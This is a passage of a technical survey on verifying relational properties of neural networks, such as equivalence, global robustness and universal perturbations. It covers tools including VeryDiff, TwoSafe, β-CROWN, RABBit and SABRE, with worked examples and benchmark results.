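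In an earlier example, where y is the output of an unstable ReLU, forward propagation of linear bounds could prove only that ReLU(y + 2) − ReLU(y + 1) is at least 0.625. A zonotope gives exactly 1, because both terms contain the same expression for y, including its error symbol, and this expression cancels in the subtraction.

Shared symbols can also represent a shared perturbation. In Question A, let the shift d be the symbol e₁. The margins are then

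0.75e₁ + 0.3125 + 0.1875e₂ for input 0, and 0.5 − e₁ for input 4.

A linear program over the two symbols gives a lower bound of 0.286 on the larger margin, which proves the property. The bound cannot reach the optimum of 0.375 because the parallel lines fix the slope at 0.75.

### A third zonotope for the difference

Error symbols cause trouble when one subtracts two runs. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with the network

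N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose two copies of the network receive the same input. The first ReLU is always active, but the second is unstable, so each copy introduces its own error symbol. Subtracting the two zonotopes cancels the input symbols and leaves 0.5e₃′ − 0.5e₃″. The resulting range is [−1, 1], although the outputs are identical. (The paper's coefficient of 0.5 is twice as large as necessary. The rule above gives 0.25, and a range of [−0.5, 0.5].)

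The copies cannot share one error symbol, because the two runs are generally at different positions between the lines. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) instead computes a third zonotope, the differential zonotope, which encloses the difference between the runs at every layer. All three zonotopes use the same list of symbols. A pair of values (y, y′) belongs to the enclosed set only if a single choice of symbol values produces y, y′ and y − y′. In the example, the differential zonotope starts at zero and stays there, so the range is [0, 0].

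Teuber and colleagues built this method into VeryDiff, a tool for verifying that two networks are equivalent. It applies the difference formula from the previous section to weighted sums, symbol by symbol. Interval arithmetic gave the bounds [−0.25, 0.5] for 0.125y₂ − 0.125y₃, the difference between the three-neuron network and its copy with rounded output weights. In a zonotope, y₂ and y₃ share the symbol for x, which narrows the range to about [−0.17, 0.42].

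The ReLU rule has the same nine cases as DiffPoly, and only three need a new error symbol. When one ReLU is unstable and the other inactive, the differential zonotope reuses the unstable one's error symbol. When the first is unstable and the second active, the output difference is Δz + ReLU(−z), and VeryDiff relaxes the second term with a new symbol. The case with the runs swapped is similar.

When both ReLUs are unstable, VeryDiff uses only the range of Δz, from l to u. The rule is

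λΔz + ν − max(−l, u) ≤ Δy ≤ λΔz + ν,

where λ is u/(u − l), limited to the interval from 0 to 1, and ν = λ · max(0, −l). If l is negative and u positive, the upper line is the one Wang and colleagues use. The lower line has to be parallel to it, which loses precision unless l = −u. The rule can also lose the sign of a difference: if Δz is known to lie between 0 and u, the lower limit is Δz − u, which may be negative. That would be a drawback for monotonicity, but equivalence only requires differences to be small.

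### Results on equivalence

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks and their pruned copies. The outputs had to agree to within 0.05 for the aircraft networks and 1 for MNIST. Each query had a two-minute limit on one processor thread. Marabou is a complete single-run verifier, and NNEquiv is an earlier tool for checking equivalence.

| Verifier | Aircraft, proofs | Aircraft, counterexamples | MNIST, proofs | MNIST, counterexamples |
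|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proves the most properties, but α,β-CROWN finds more counterexamples on MNIST, probably because of its attack algorithms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on a graphics processor.

With the differential zonotope turned off, VeryDiff proves 23 of the MNIST properties instead of 352. For the aircraft networks, the number barely changes, from 150 to 149. VeryDiff also splits the input region when its bounds are too loose, and this probably works well enough on its own for the aircraft networks because they have only five inputs.

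### Why the same class is harder to prove than similar scores

For classifiers, one might instead require that both networks always choose the same class. The differential zonotope does not help prove this property. VeryDiff proved 885 properties with it and 895 without it on one set of MNIST queries, and 1,401 with it and 1,433 without it on another. Computing it left less time for splitting.

Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of difference bounds in general. Suppose that class j's lead over class k is at most 0.5 smaller in the second network than in the first. If we know only that the first lead is not negative, the second may be as low as −0.5, so we cannot conclude that the second network also scores j at least as high as k. We can conclude this only if we know that the first lead is at least 0.5.

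A confidence threshold can guarantee such a lead. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities,

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the network's confidence is the largest of them. If class i has a probability of at least τ, then (1 − τ)exp(zᵢ) is at least τ times the sum of the other exponentials, and so at least τ exp(zⱼ) for each rival j. Taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ t, where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

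A confidence of 0.9 therefore means a lead of at least 2.2 over every other class. Teuber and colleagues require the second network to choose the same class whenever the first is at least this confident. The condition on the leads is linear, so they can check the property with one linear program over the symbols for each pair of classes.

The condition is exact for two classes, but with more it also admits some inputs whose confidence is below the threshold, because many other classes can each have a logit 2.2 below the top one and still have a sizeable total probability. With five classes, the confidence can be as low as 0.69 for a threshold of 0.9 and 0.96 for a threshold of 0.99.

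They tested this property on small networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and on pruned and retrained copies. Of 1,600 queries, 1,427 had counterexamples. VeryDiff proved 77 of the rest, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. VeryDiff still proved 73 queries without the differential zonotope, which mainly makes it faster. The speedup from the differential zonotope shrinks as the threshold approaches 1, when the weights of the two networks differ more, and when the networks have four hidden layers instead of two.

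### Encoding two nearby inputs

In an equivalence problem, both networks receive the same input, so the differential zonotope starts at zero. Global robustness concerns two different inputs to one network. Athavale and colleagues adapt VeryDiff to this problem in a verifier called TwoSafe. The rule for weighted sums becomes simpler because both runs use the same weights, but how to encode the inputs is less obvious.

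The table shows five encodings for an input coordinate between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1.

| Encoding | x | x′ | x − x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common symbol | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.1e₂ |
| Independent symbols, subtracted | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ |
| Independent symbols, separate difference | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₂ | 0.1e₃ |
| Extra symbol for x′ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ | 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.1e₂ | −0.1e₂ |
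| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ | 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃ | 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃ |

The common symbol is unsound because it makes x and x′ equal, so the verifier never checks a pair such as 0 and 0.1, even if the third column allows it.

Independent symbols are sound but loose. If one subtracts them, the difference ranges from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is lost. Giving the difference its own symbol restores the range from −0.1 to 0.1, but the verifier no longer sees how the difference depends on x. This matters because the ReLU rule combines the two in expressions such as Δz − λz. With λ = 0.5, the expression is

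0.1e₃ − 0.5(0.5 + 0.5e₁), with the range [−0.6, 0.1].

An extra symbol for x′ keeps the dependence but lets x′ range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report a counterexample outside the allowed region. Shrinking the common part to 0.4e₁ would keep x′ inside the region, but x would then cover only 0.1 to 0.9, which is unsound again.

The halo encoding splits the tolerance into two halves. The shared symbol e₁ sets the approximate position of both inputs, and each input can move up to 0.05 from there with a private symbol. For a general interval with centre c and half-width r, the coefficients are r − ε/2 for the shared symbol and ε/2 for each private one. The same expression as before becomes

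0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃ − 0.5(0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂), with the range [−0.55, 0.05].

No encoding can give a tighter range, because the pair (0.9, 1) gives −0.55 and the pair (0.1, 0) gives 0.05, so both endpoints are reached. The allowed pairs (x, x′) form a hexagon, which is the unit square without the two corners where the inputs are too far apart. The three symbols generate exactly this hexagon. Athavale and colleagues proved that the encoding is exact for any interval and any smaller tolerance, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

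For Question B, the halo encoding is

x = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₂ and x′ = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The first ReLU is unstable in both runs, and its input difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The ReLU rule gives the output difference 0.025e₂ − 0.025e₃ + 0.05e₄, whose range is exactly [−0.1, 0.1]. Subtracting the two runs' zonotopes would give a bound of 0.45, the same as with separate triangles.

### Splitting symbols instead of inputs

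If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones. For a single run, it can cut the input region in half. For pairs of inputs, cutting both ranges at the same place and checking only pairs within the same half is unsound, because an adversarial pair may well straddle the cut. For example, cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51.

TwoSafe halves the range of a symbol instead. To split a symbol, it replaces the symbol's coefficient g in each of the three zonotopes with g/2 and moves that zonotope's centre by −g/2 in one case and +g/2 in the other. Splitting the shared symbol in the example gives inputs from 0 to 0.55 in one case and from 0.45 to 1 in the other. Both cases contain the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Every pair in the original zonotope comes from some choice of symbol values, and that choice falls in at least one of the halves.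 Athavale and colleagues checked this proof in Isabelle as well.

On the region [−1, 5], one split is enough to make the bound for the three-neuron network exact. The halo encoding has centre 2 and a coefficient of 2.95 for the shared symbol. Splitting this symbol produces two cases:

| Range of both inputs | Unstable ReLUs | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2.05 | First and second | 0.1 |
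| 1.95 to 5 | Third | 0.1 |

The earlier bound of 0.2 relied on the first ReLU being inactive while the third was active, and neither case allows this combination.

For larger networks, TwoSafe estimates how strongly each input symbol affects the output ranges, both directly and through the error symbols of unstable ReLUs, and splits the input symbol with the largest effect. It can also split private symbols.

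### Global robustness for confident predictions

Nearby inputs can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so a global property for classifiers must allow exceptions or use a different output condition. Fukuda and colleagues limit the change in an output score and refine their bounds by splitting difference variables instead of zonotope symbols.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* proposes to exempt uncertain predictions. A network satisfies this property for a tolerance ε and a threshold τ if, for all inputs x and y in the region,

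|x − y| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ imply class(x) = class(y).

Athavale and colleagues call this definition asymmetric because only x has to be confident. It rules out small perturbations that turn a confident "dog" into a low-confidence "cat". Their weaker, symmetric definition adds the condition conf(y) > τ, so it rules out only changes from one confident prediction to a different confident prediction. The symmetric definition seems sufficient where a person reviews all uncertain predictions, although an attacker could still cause extra reviews.

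To violate the asymmetric property, a perturbation must reduce a lead from more than t, the value from the softmax calculation, to zero or below. To violate the symmetric one, it must reduce the lead to below −t, a change of more than 2t. For example, if a network has one input x and the scores x and 0, a threshold of 0.75 makes t about 1.1. At a tolerance of 1.5, the symmetric property holds but the asymmetric one fails, because the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 get different classes and the network is confident about the first.

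To verify either property, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different classes j and k. A solution assigns values to the symbols that give class j a lead of at least t in the first run and class k a lead of at least t in the second (or at least zero, for the asymmetric property). The difference between the outputs must also match the differential zonotope. If no program has a solution, the property holds.

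### Comparison with the Marabou-based method

The 2024 method runs Marabou on a product network. Marabou handles the ReLUs exactly, but the method has to approximate softmax, using 35 line segments for the sigmoid function. Its error depends on the number of classes. With two classes, it is negligible. With three, the confidence can be wrong by about 0.17, and with five by about 0.34. (Athavale and colleagues put the figure for five classes at 0.40.)

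This error left a gap in one of the original experiments, which tested whether a three-class network for predicting reoffending gives the same class to people who differ in ethnicity. The method took almost three hours to prove this for confidence above 0.999 and found a violation at 0.969, but it could not determine whether the property holds between these two values.

Athavale and colleagues compared TwoSafe with this baseline on four networks. Law has 7 ReLUs and predicts bar exam results. LHC has 80 ReLUs and classifies particle jets. ACAS Xu is an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs. HAR has 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, and recognises physical activities such as walking from sensor data. Each proof attempt was limited to two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The table gives selected results, with the time for each successful proof.

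| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric, TwoSafe | Asymmetric, baseline | Symmetric, TwoSafe | Symmetric, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | False alarm | Timeout | False alarm |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | False alarm | 58 s | False alarm |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | False alarm | 38 s | False alarm |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Timeout | 6,914 s | False alarm |
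| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | Timeout | 6,355 s | False alarm |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | Timeout | 146 s | Timeout |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | Out of memory | 11 s | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Counterexample | Out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Out of memory | 11 s | Out of memory |

The false alarms are spurious counterexamples caused by the softmax approximation. Where TwoSafe proved the property, a manual check confirmed that the baseline's counterexample was spurious. For LHC at a threshold of 0.7, where TwoSafe timed out, the table also lists the counterexample as spurious, but neither tool determined whether the property holds.

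TwoSafe is much better on the three larger networks, and the two tools are similar on Law. Network size alone does not determine the difficulty. All proofs for HAR, the largest network, succeeded without splitting, probably in part because its training kept the weights small. The symmetric proofs for ACAS Xu needed between 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. These proofs cover only part of the input space, since three of the five inputs are confined to narrow ranges.

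The symmetric property is easier to satisfy, but its proofs sometimes take longer. For LHC at a threshold of 0.9, the asymmetric proof took 0.7 seconds and the symmetric one 38, even though the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one. A counterexample to the symmetric property also violates the asymmetric one, so the counterexample for HAR disproves both, although TwoSafe ran out of memory on the asymmetric query.

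The Isabelle proofs cover the encoding and the splitting rule over the real numbers, but not the program. Teuber and colleagues point out that the available equivalence tools lack a systematic argument that rounding errors cannot make them unsound.

### Guarantees about predictions that never occur

Both confidence-based properties hold trivially if the network is never confident enough. TwoSafe therefore evaluates the centres of the zonotopes it examines, looking for an input with confidence above the threshold. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs in the table may be vacuous.

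Even a single confident input does not show that the guarantee covers many of the inputs seen in practice. The threshold is also only as meaningful as the network's confidence. For example, dividing all output scores by a large constant leaves every predicted class unchanged but brings the confidence close to 1/n for n classes. The network would then satisfy both properties without being any more robust. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* treats this as a calibration problem and leaves it to separate methods. Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

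## Splitting the problem into cases across runs

When its bounds are too loose, TwoSafe halves the range of a zonotope symbol. The leading single-run verifiers usually split an unstable ReLU instead, assuming in one case that its input is at least zero and in the other that it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each case, and the smaller of the two holds for the original problem.

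*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of this procedure, called branch and bound, and shows that earlier verifiers such as Reluplex are special cases. The algorithm keeps a list of open cases and removes a case once its lower bound is positive. Otherwise it looks for a real counterexample in the case, and splits the case if it finds none. The property is true if the list becomes empty.

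Splitting gets past the convex barrier. The earlier example

g(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

has a minimum of 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, but relaxing each ReLU separately gives a bound of −0.5. If the first ReLU is inactive, the bound rises to 0.5. If it is active, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits the second ReLU. This gives 2.5 − 2x₁ in one case and 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ in the other, and both are at least 0.5. Three cases are enough for an exact bound.

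A network with n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so much depends on which ReLU the verifier splits first. Bunel and colleagues' selection rule, which later work calls BaBSR, estimates the gain from numbers that backward substitution has already computed. A ReLU with coefficient A, bias b and a relaxation line sz + t contributes A(sb + t) to the constant of the linear bound. After a split it contributes As′b, where s′ is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The estimated gain is therefore

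A(s′ − s)b − At.

The estimate ignores effects on earlier layers, but it needs no new bound computation. The order in which the verifier visits open cases also matters when the property is false. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) first visit the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10.

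### Multipliers for the sign constraints

When a ReLU is split, CROWN can treat it as linear but cannot use the assumption about the sign of its input, so it is incomplete even with unlimited splitting. In the three-neuron network on [−1, 5], the case where the second ReLU is active and the other two are inactive contains no inputs, because x would have to be both at least 1 and at most −0.5. CROWN still concretises −0.25 − 0.875(x − 1) over the whole region and gets a lower bound of −3.75, although f never falls below −0.5. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier needs a linear programming solver to detect that the case is empty.

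*Beta-CROWN* adds the missing constraints to the backward pass. If a case assumes z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from the linear lower bound, and if it assumes z ≤ 0, the method adds βz, where β ≥ 0 is a multiplier. Neither change can raise the expression anywhere in the case, so the result is still a lower bound. The recursion from the single-run method becomes

Aₖ₋₁ = (Aₖ ⊙ sₖ + vₖ)Wₖ,

where vₖ contains −β for each neuron assumed active, +β for each neuron assumed inactive and 0 for the rest. The same vector also multiplies the biases.

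In the empty case above, giving the first two ReLUs the same multiplier adds

β(x + 0.5) − β(x − 1) = 1.5β

to the bound, which becomes −3.75 + 1.5β. It grows without limit as β increases, which reveals that the case is empty.

Any multipliers β ≥ 0 give a sound bound, and β = 0 gives CROWN's bound. The verifier can therefore optimize the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent and stop at any time. For fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same value as a linear program that includes the sign constraints. That linear program is exact if every unstable ReLU has been split, so the method is complete when combined with branch and bound.

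The speedup is large because a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. On the "Base" network from a set of CIFAR-10 benchmarks, with a limit of one hour per property, β-CROWN took 118 seconds on average and left 3 percent of the properties undecided. A verifier that solves a linear program for each case took 2,368 seconds and left 36 percent undecided. It examined about 1,000 cases per property, whereas β-CROWN examined about 208,000. The earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues, which splits cases without the multipliers, took 695 seconds and left 17 percent undecided. The times for the other verifiers come from their publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

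### Why a complete verifier for each run is not enough

Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024) point out in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* that complete single-run verifiers are incomplete for relational properties. In Question A, for example, each input has its own real counterexample, which splitting cannot remove.

The problem lies in verifying each run separately. A complete verifier remains complete if it receives both runs as one product network with the shared shift as its input. Bunel and colleagues note that a final layer can encode an "or" condition by taking a maximum. For two margins, a single extra ReLU does this:

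max(m₁, m₂) = m₁ + ReLU(m₂ − m₁).

If this ReLU is unstable, its lower line with slope α gives (1 − α)m₁ + αm₂. This is the weighted average of the margins that RACoon uses, with α as the weight on m₂. A general single-run verifier could therefore find RACoon's joint bound for two runs and also split the problem into cases. However, each additional run adds its own unstable ReLUs, so the verifier needs more computation.

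### How a split in one run helps the other

With a slope of 0 for the unstable ReLU, the linear bounds in Question A are −0.25 for input 0 and 0.5 − d for input 4. The joint bound is −0.25. Splitting the ReLU in the run on input 0 gives the same two cases as the binary variable in the exact encoding. The larger margin is at least 0.375 if d ≥ −0.5 and at least 1 if d ≤ −0.5, so the joint bound rises to the exact value of 0.375.

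The second case needs the multiplier, because without it bound propagation would still allow d = 1 and return −0.25. With the multiplier, the bound for input 0 becomes −0.25 + β(d + 0.5). For β = 1, the average of this bound and 0.5 − d is 0.375 for every d, which is enough for a proof. The joint bound approaches 1 if β grows while the weight on input 0 shrinks. The split concerns a neuron in one run, but both runs receive the same shift, so the sign constraint also rules out the shifts that make the other input fail.

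In Question B, without difference variables, the best upper bound on f(x) − f(x′) was 0.45. Split the first ReLU in the run on x:

- If it is active, f(x) = x + 0.25. The lower line with slope 1 gives f(x′) ≥ x′ + 0.25, so the difference is at most x − x′, which is at most 0.1.
- If it is inactive, f(x) = −0.25. The lower line with slope 0 gives f(x′) ≥ −0.25, so the difference is at most 0.

One split therefore reduces the upper bound from 0.45 to the exact value of 0.1. The ReLU in the other run is still relaxed, but its slope can now differ between the two cases. Swapping the inputs gives the lower bound, −0.1.

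Splitting the ReLU in the run on x′ instead would leave the upper bound at 0.45, because the upper line for x would still be loose. The verifier could lower this bound by recomputing the ranges. For instance, if x′ ≥ −0.5, then x ≥ −0.6, which tightens the upper line for x, but the bound still falls only to about 0.19.

### RABBit

RABBit is a branch-and-bound verifier for universal perturbations. It starts with RACoon, which chooses the slopes of several runs together, and then refines the result with two algorithms.

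Strong bounding, the algorithm that solved Question A, takes a subset of the runs and splits ReLUs in any of them. For each case it maximises RACoon's joint bound G, with the multipliers for the sign constraints as additional variables. If the resulting bound is positive in every case, no perturbation defeats all runs in the subset.

The weakness of splitting the runs jointly is that it divides each run into fewer parts for a given number of cases. With four runs divided equally, 10,000 cases allow only 10 parts per run, since 10⁴ = 10,000. Splitting each run separately would allow 2,500 parts per run for the same number of cases.

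Strong branching therefore treats the runs separately, but keeps each result as a linear function of the shared perturbation. It takes a linear bound a · δ + b from RACoon, fixes the coefficients a, and uses branch and bound to raise the constant to a certified lower bound on

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (m(δ) − a · δ).

For example, backward substitution gave g ≥ 0.5 − x₁ for the function g. Keeping the coefficient −1 and minimising g + x₁ over all four sign combinations gives 1.5, so the improved bound is g ≥ 1.5 − x₁. The minimum of this bound over the input region is 0.5, the exact minimum of g, and the bound still depends on x₁. An ordinary branch-and-bound verifier would return only 0.5, with no x₁ term to cancel against terms from another run. The result depends on the coefficients, which RABBit takes from the groups of runs for which RACoon found the best joint bounds.

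A final mixed-integer program combines the two kinds of result. As in RACoon, zᵢ = 1 means that run i counts as correct, and the program minimises the number of correct runs under one shared perturbation. Strong branching supplies linear bounds with better constants. For every subset S in which strong bounding has ruled out a common perturbation, the program also includes the constraint

Σ over i in S of zᵢ ≥ 1.

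For example, if strong bounding proves for each pair among three runs that the two runs cannot both be wrong, then at least two of the three are always correct.

With two classes, strong bounding could in principle decide every subset, and the results would determine the exact number of correct runs. But k runs have 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each may require exponentially many cases. RABBit considers only subsets of the 10 most promising runs on CIFAR-10 and the 24 most promising on MNIST, and it stops at a time limit, so Suresh and colleagues describe it as sound but incomplete.

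### Results on universal perturbations

The table shows certified accuracy under a shared perturbation, averaged over ten sets of 50 correctly classified images. Each method had up to 50 minutes per set. α,β-CROWN verified each image separately.

| Network and training | Radius | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 65.4% |
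| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 51.6% | 53.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 54.8% | 61.2% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.07 | 60.6% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 58.4% | 76.6% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
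| MNIST ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 45.8% | 50.4% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 44.6% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

RABBit certifies 15.6 percentage points more than RACoon on average, but only 4.4 points more than α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN splits cases without linking the runs, so case splitting alone accounts for most of the improvement over RACoon. RACoon does not split cases and cannot use the extra time. But in the experiments with RaVeN at larger radii on a different CIFAR-10 network, the relational method without splitting did better than α,β-CROWN.

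The 13-point gain over α,β-CROWN on the MNIST network with SABR training is an outlier. GCP-CROWN, another single-run verifier with case splitting, reached 60.2 percent there, 3.2 points behind RABBit. RABBit gains between 0.6 and 4.8 points over the best earlier verifier in each row. It also stayed ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout the time limit on the three CIFAR-10 networks for which Suresh and colleagues plot accuracy over time, so that lead does not depend on when the test stopped.

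Strong bounding and strong branching differ by at most one percentage point, and combining them adds at most 1.6 points to the better one. Suresh and colleagues also compared RABBit with RaVeN on sets of five images, because RaVeN's constraints for every pair of runs require too much computation for sets of 50. On an MNIST network with DiffAI training, RABBit certified 82 percent and RaVeN 66 percent. On a CIFAR-10 network with CITRUS training, RABBit certified 82 percent and RaVeN 79 percent.

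### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RABBit splits individual neurons, while SABRE, a verifier for global robustness by Fukuda and colleagues, splits difference variables. One case assumes that the input difference Δz of a ReLU is at least zero, and the other that it is at most zero. In both cases, the output difference Δy lies between 0 and Δz, and both bounds are linear. This removes the part of the relaxation where Δy and Δz have opposite signs.

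The two-layer example by Wang and colleagues shows the benefit. Its inputs may change by r₁ and r₂, each at most 0.1 in absolute value. Difference bounds without splitting limit the change in the outer ReLU's input to 0.25. Now split on the sign of r₁ + 0.5r₂, the input difference of the first inner ReLU. If it is not negative, the change is at most

(r₁ + 0.5r₂) − 0.5(r₂ − 0.5r₁) + 0.075 = 1.25r₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2,

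and at least −0.1375. The other case is the mirror image, because swapping the two runs reverses the sign of every difference. The bound on the absolute change is therefore 0.2, which is exact.

Splitting the same ReLU in only one run also lowers the upper limit to 0.2 but leaves the lower limit at −0.25. A verifier that checks both limits would have to split the copy in the other run too, unless it uses the symmetry. A split on the difference improves both limits at once.

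SABRE remains incomplete because knowing the sign of Δz does not determine Δy. A ReLU with a known input sign is linear, but a difference with a known sign can still be anywhere between 0 and Δz. On the region [−1, 5], all three ReLUs of the three-neuron network have the same input difference r, so one split fixes all three signs. For r ≤ 0, the bound is

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ 0 − 0.875r − 1.125r = −2r ≤ 0.2.

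The true limit is 0.1, but there are no more signs to fix. Including the triangles for the individual runs does not help, because they still allow a difference of 0.2 at x = 2 and x′ = 2.1.

Splitting a single neuron works better here. Suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU in the run on x and recomputes the ranges. If x ≥ 1, then x′ ≥ 0.9, so the first ReLU is active in both runs. If x ≤ 1, then x′ ≤ 1.1, so the third is inactive in both. With the difference bounds for the remaining ReLUs, both cases give the exact limit of 0.1. The split works because it restricts where x lies, which the sign of a difference does not. Halving the shared zonotope symbol worked on this example for the same reason.

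### Choosing a difference to split

For each case, SABRE solves a linear program that contains RaVeN's constraints and the assumed signs. If the result does not prove the property, SABRE runs the network on the two inputs from the linear program's solution. If they violate the property, the search ends; otherwise, SABRE splits again.

Fukuda and colleagues extend BaBSR to pairs of runs to choose the next difference variable to split. They derive the dual of the linear program, whose objective is a sum of terms for individual neurons and input constraints. A backward pass computes the multipliers. SABRE then estimates how each neuron's terms would change if the sign of its difference were known, and picks the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. Each estimate takes constant time and doesn't require solving another linear program.

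The choice has a large effect. With random choices, difference splitting solved 116 problems that RaVeN could not solve, compared with 204 for SABRE.

### Single neurons or differences

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems from five benchmarks, including GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. For the image networks, they tested "global" robustness only within a small box around one image, with a radius of at most 12/256 per pixel. They compared pairs of inputs in that box that differed by up to 3/256.

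The table gives the number of problems RaVeN solved, followed by the number of additional problems each splitting method solved. ClasIS chooses single neurons using the ordinary BaBSR estimate, and DualIS chooses them using the new relational estimate.

| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | ClasIS, single neurons | DualIS, single neurons | Random differences | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
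| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |

SABRE solves the most problems on four of the five benchmarks. On the aircraft and MNIST networks, even random difference splits beat carefully chosen single-neuron splits, which is good evidence that the type of split matters there. On GTSRB, SABRE's lead depends on its selection rule. Together, RaVeN and SABRE solve 319 problems and leave 498 undecided.

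The result on CIFAR-10 varies with the allowed distance between the two inputs:

| Distance ε | ClasIS | DualIS | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small ε keeps the ranges of the differences narrow, so fixing a sign removes little error. For example, the constant term in Question B's bounds of 0.5Δz ± 0.05 shrinks in proportion to the tolerance. The triangle for a single run does not shrink with ε.

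They also report that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, so each difference split improves the bound only slightly. Another of their experiments makes this part of the explanation less certain. On 45 problems, they increased the share of perturbed input coordinates from 12.5 to 100 percent, which raised the average number of unstable ReLUs from 17 to 406. SABRE's lead over the single-neuron methods grew. It solved 41 problems at the lower setting, where they solved 39 and 40, and 24 at the higher setting, where they solved 15 and 17. However, perturbing more coordinates also widens the differences, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unstable ReLUs.

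SABRE's advantage is smaller in a test that searches for the largest ε each method can certify. Averaged over all benchmarks, SABRE leads the other methods by between 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations. On GTSRB, SABRE certified a larger ε than ClasIS on five problems and a smaller one on five others.

RABBit targets universal perturbations, so Fukuda and colleagues did not compare SABRE with it directly. Their baseline, ClasIS, adapts only RABBit's strategy of splitting individual neurons, and lacks its strong branching and the final program that combines subsets of runs. ClasIS and DualIS also solve a linear program for every case, and they examined an average of fewer than 140 cases per solved problem on each of the five benchmarks. Single-neuron splitting may do better with a method like β-CROWN, which can examine hundreds of thousands of cases. Fukuda and colleagues suggest mixing both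 kinds of split in future work, possibly using the relational dual to choose between them.
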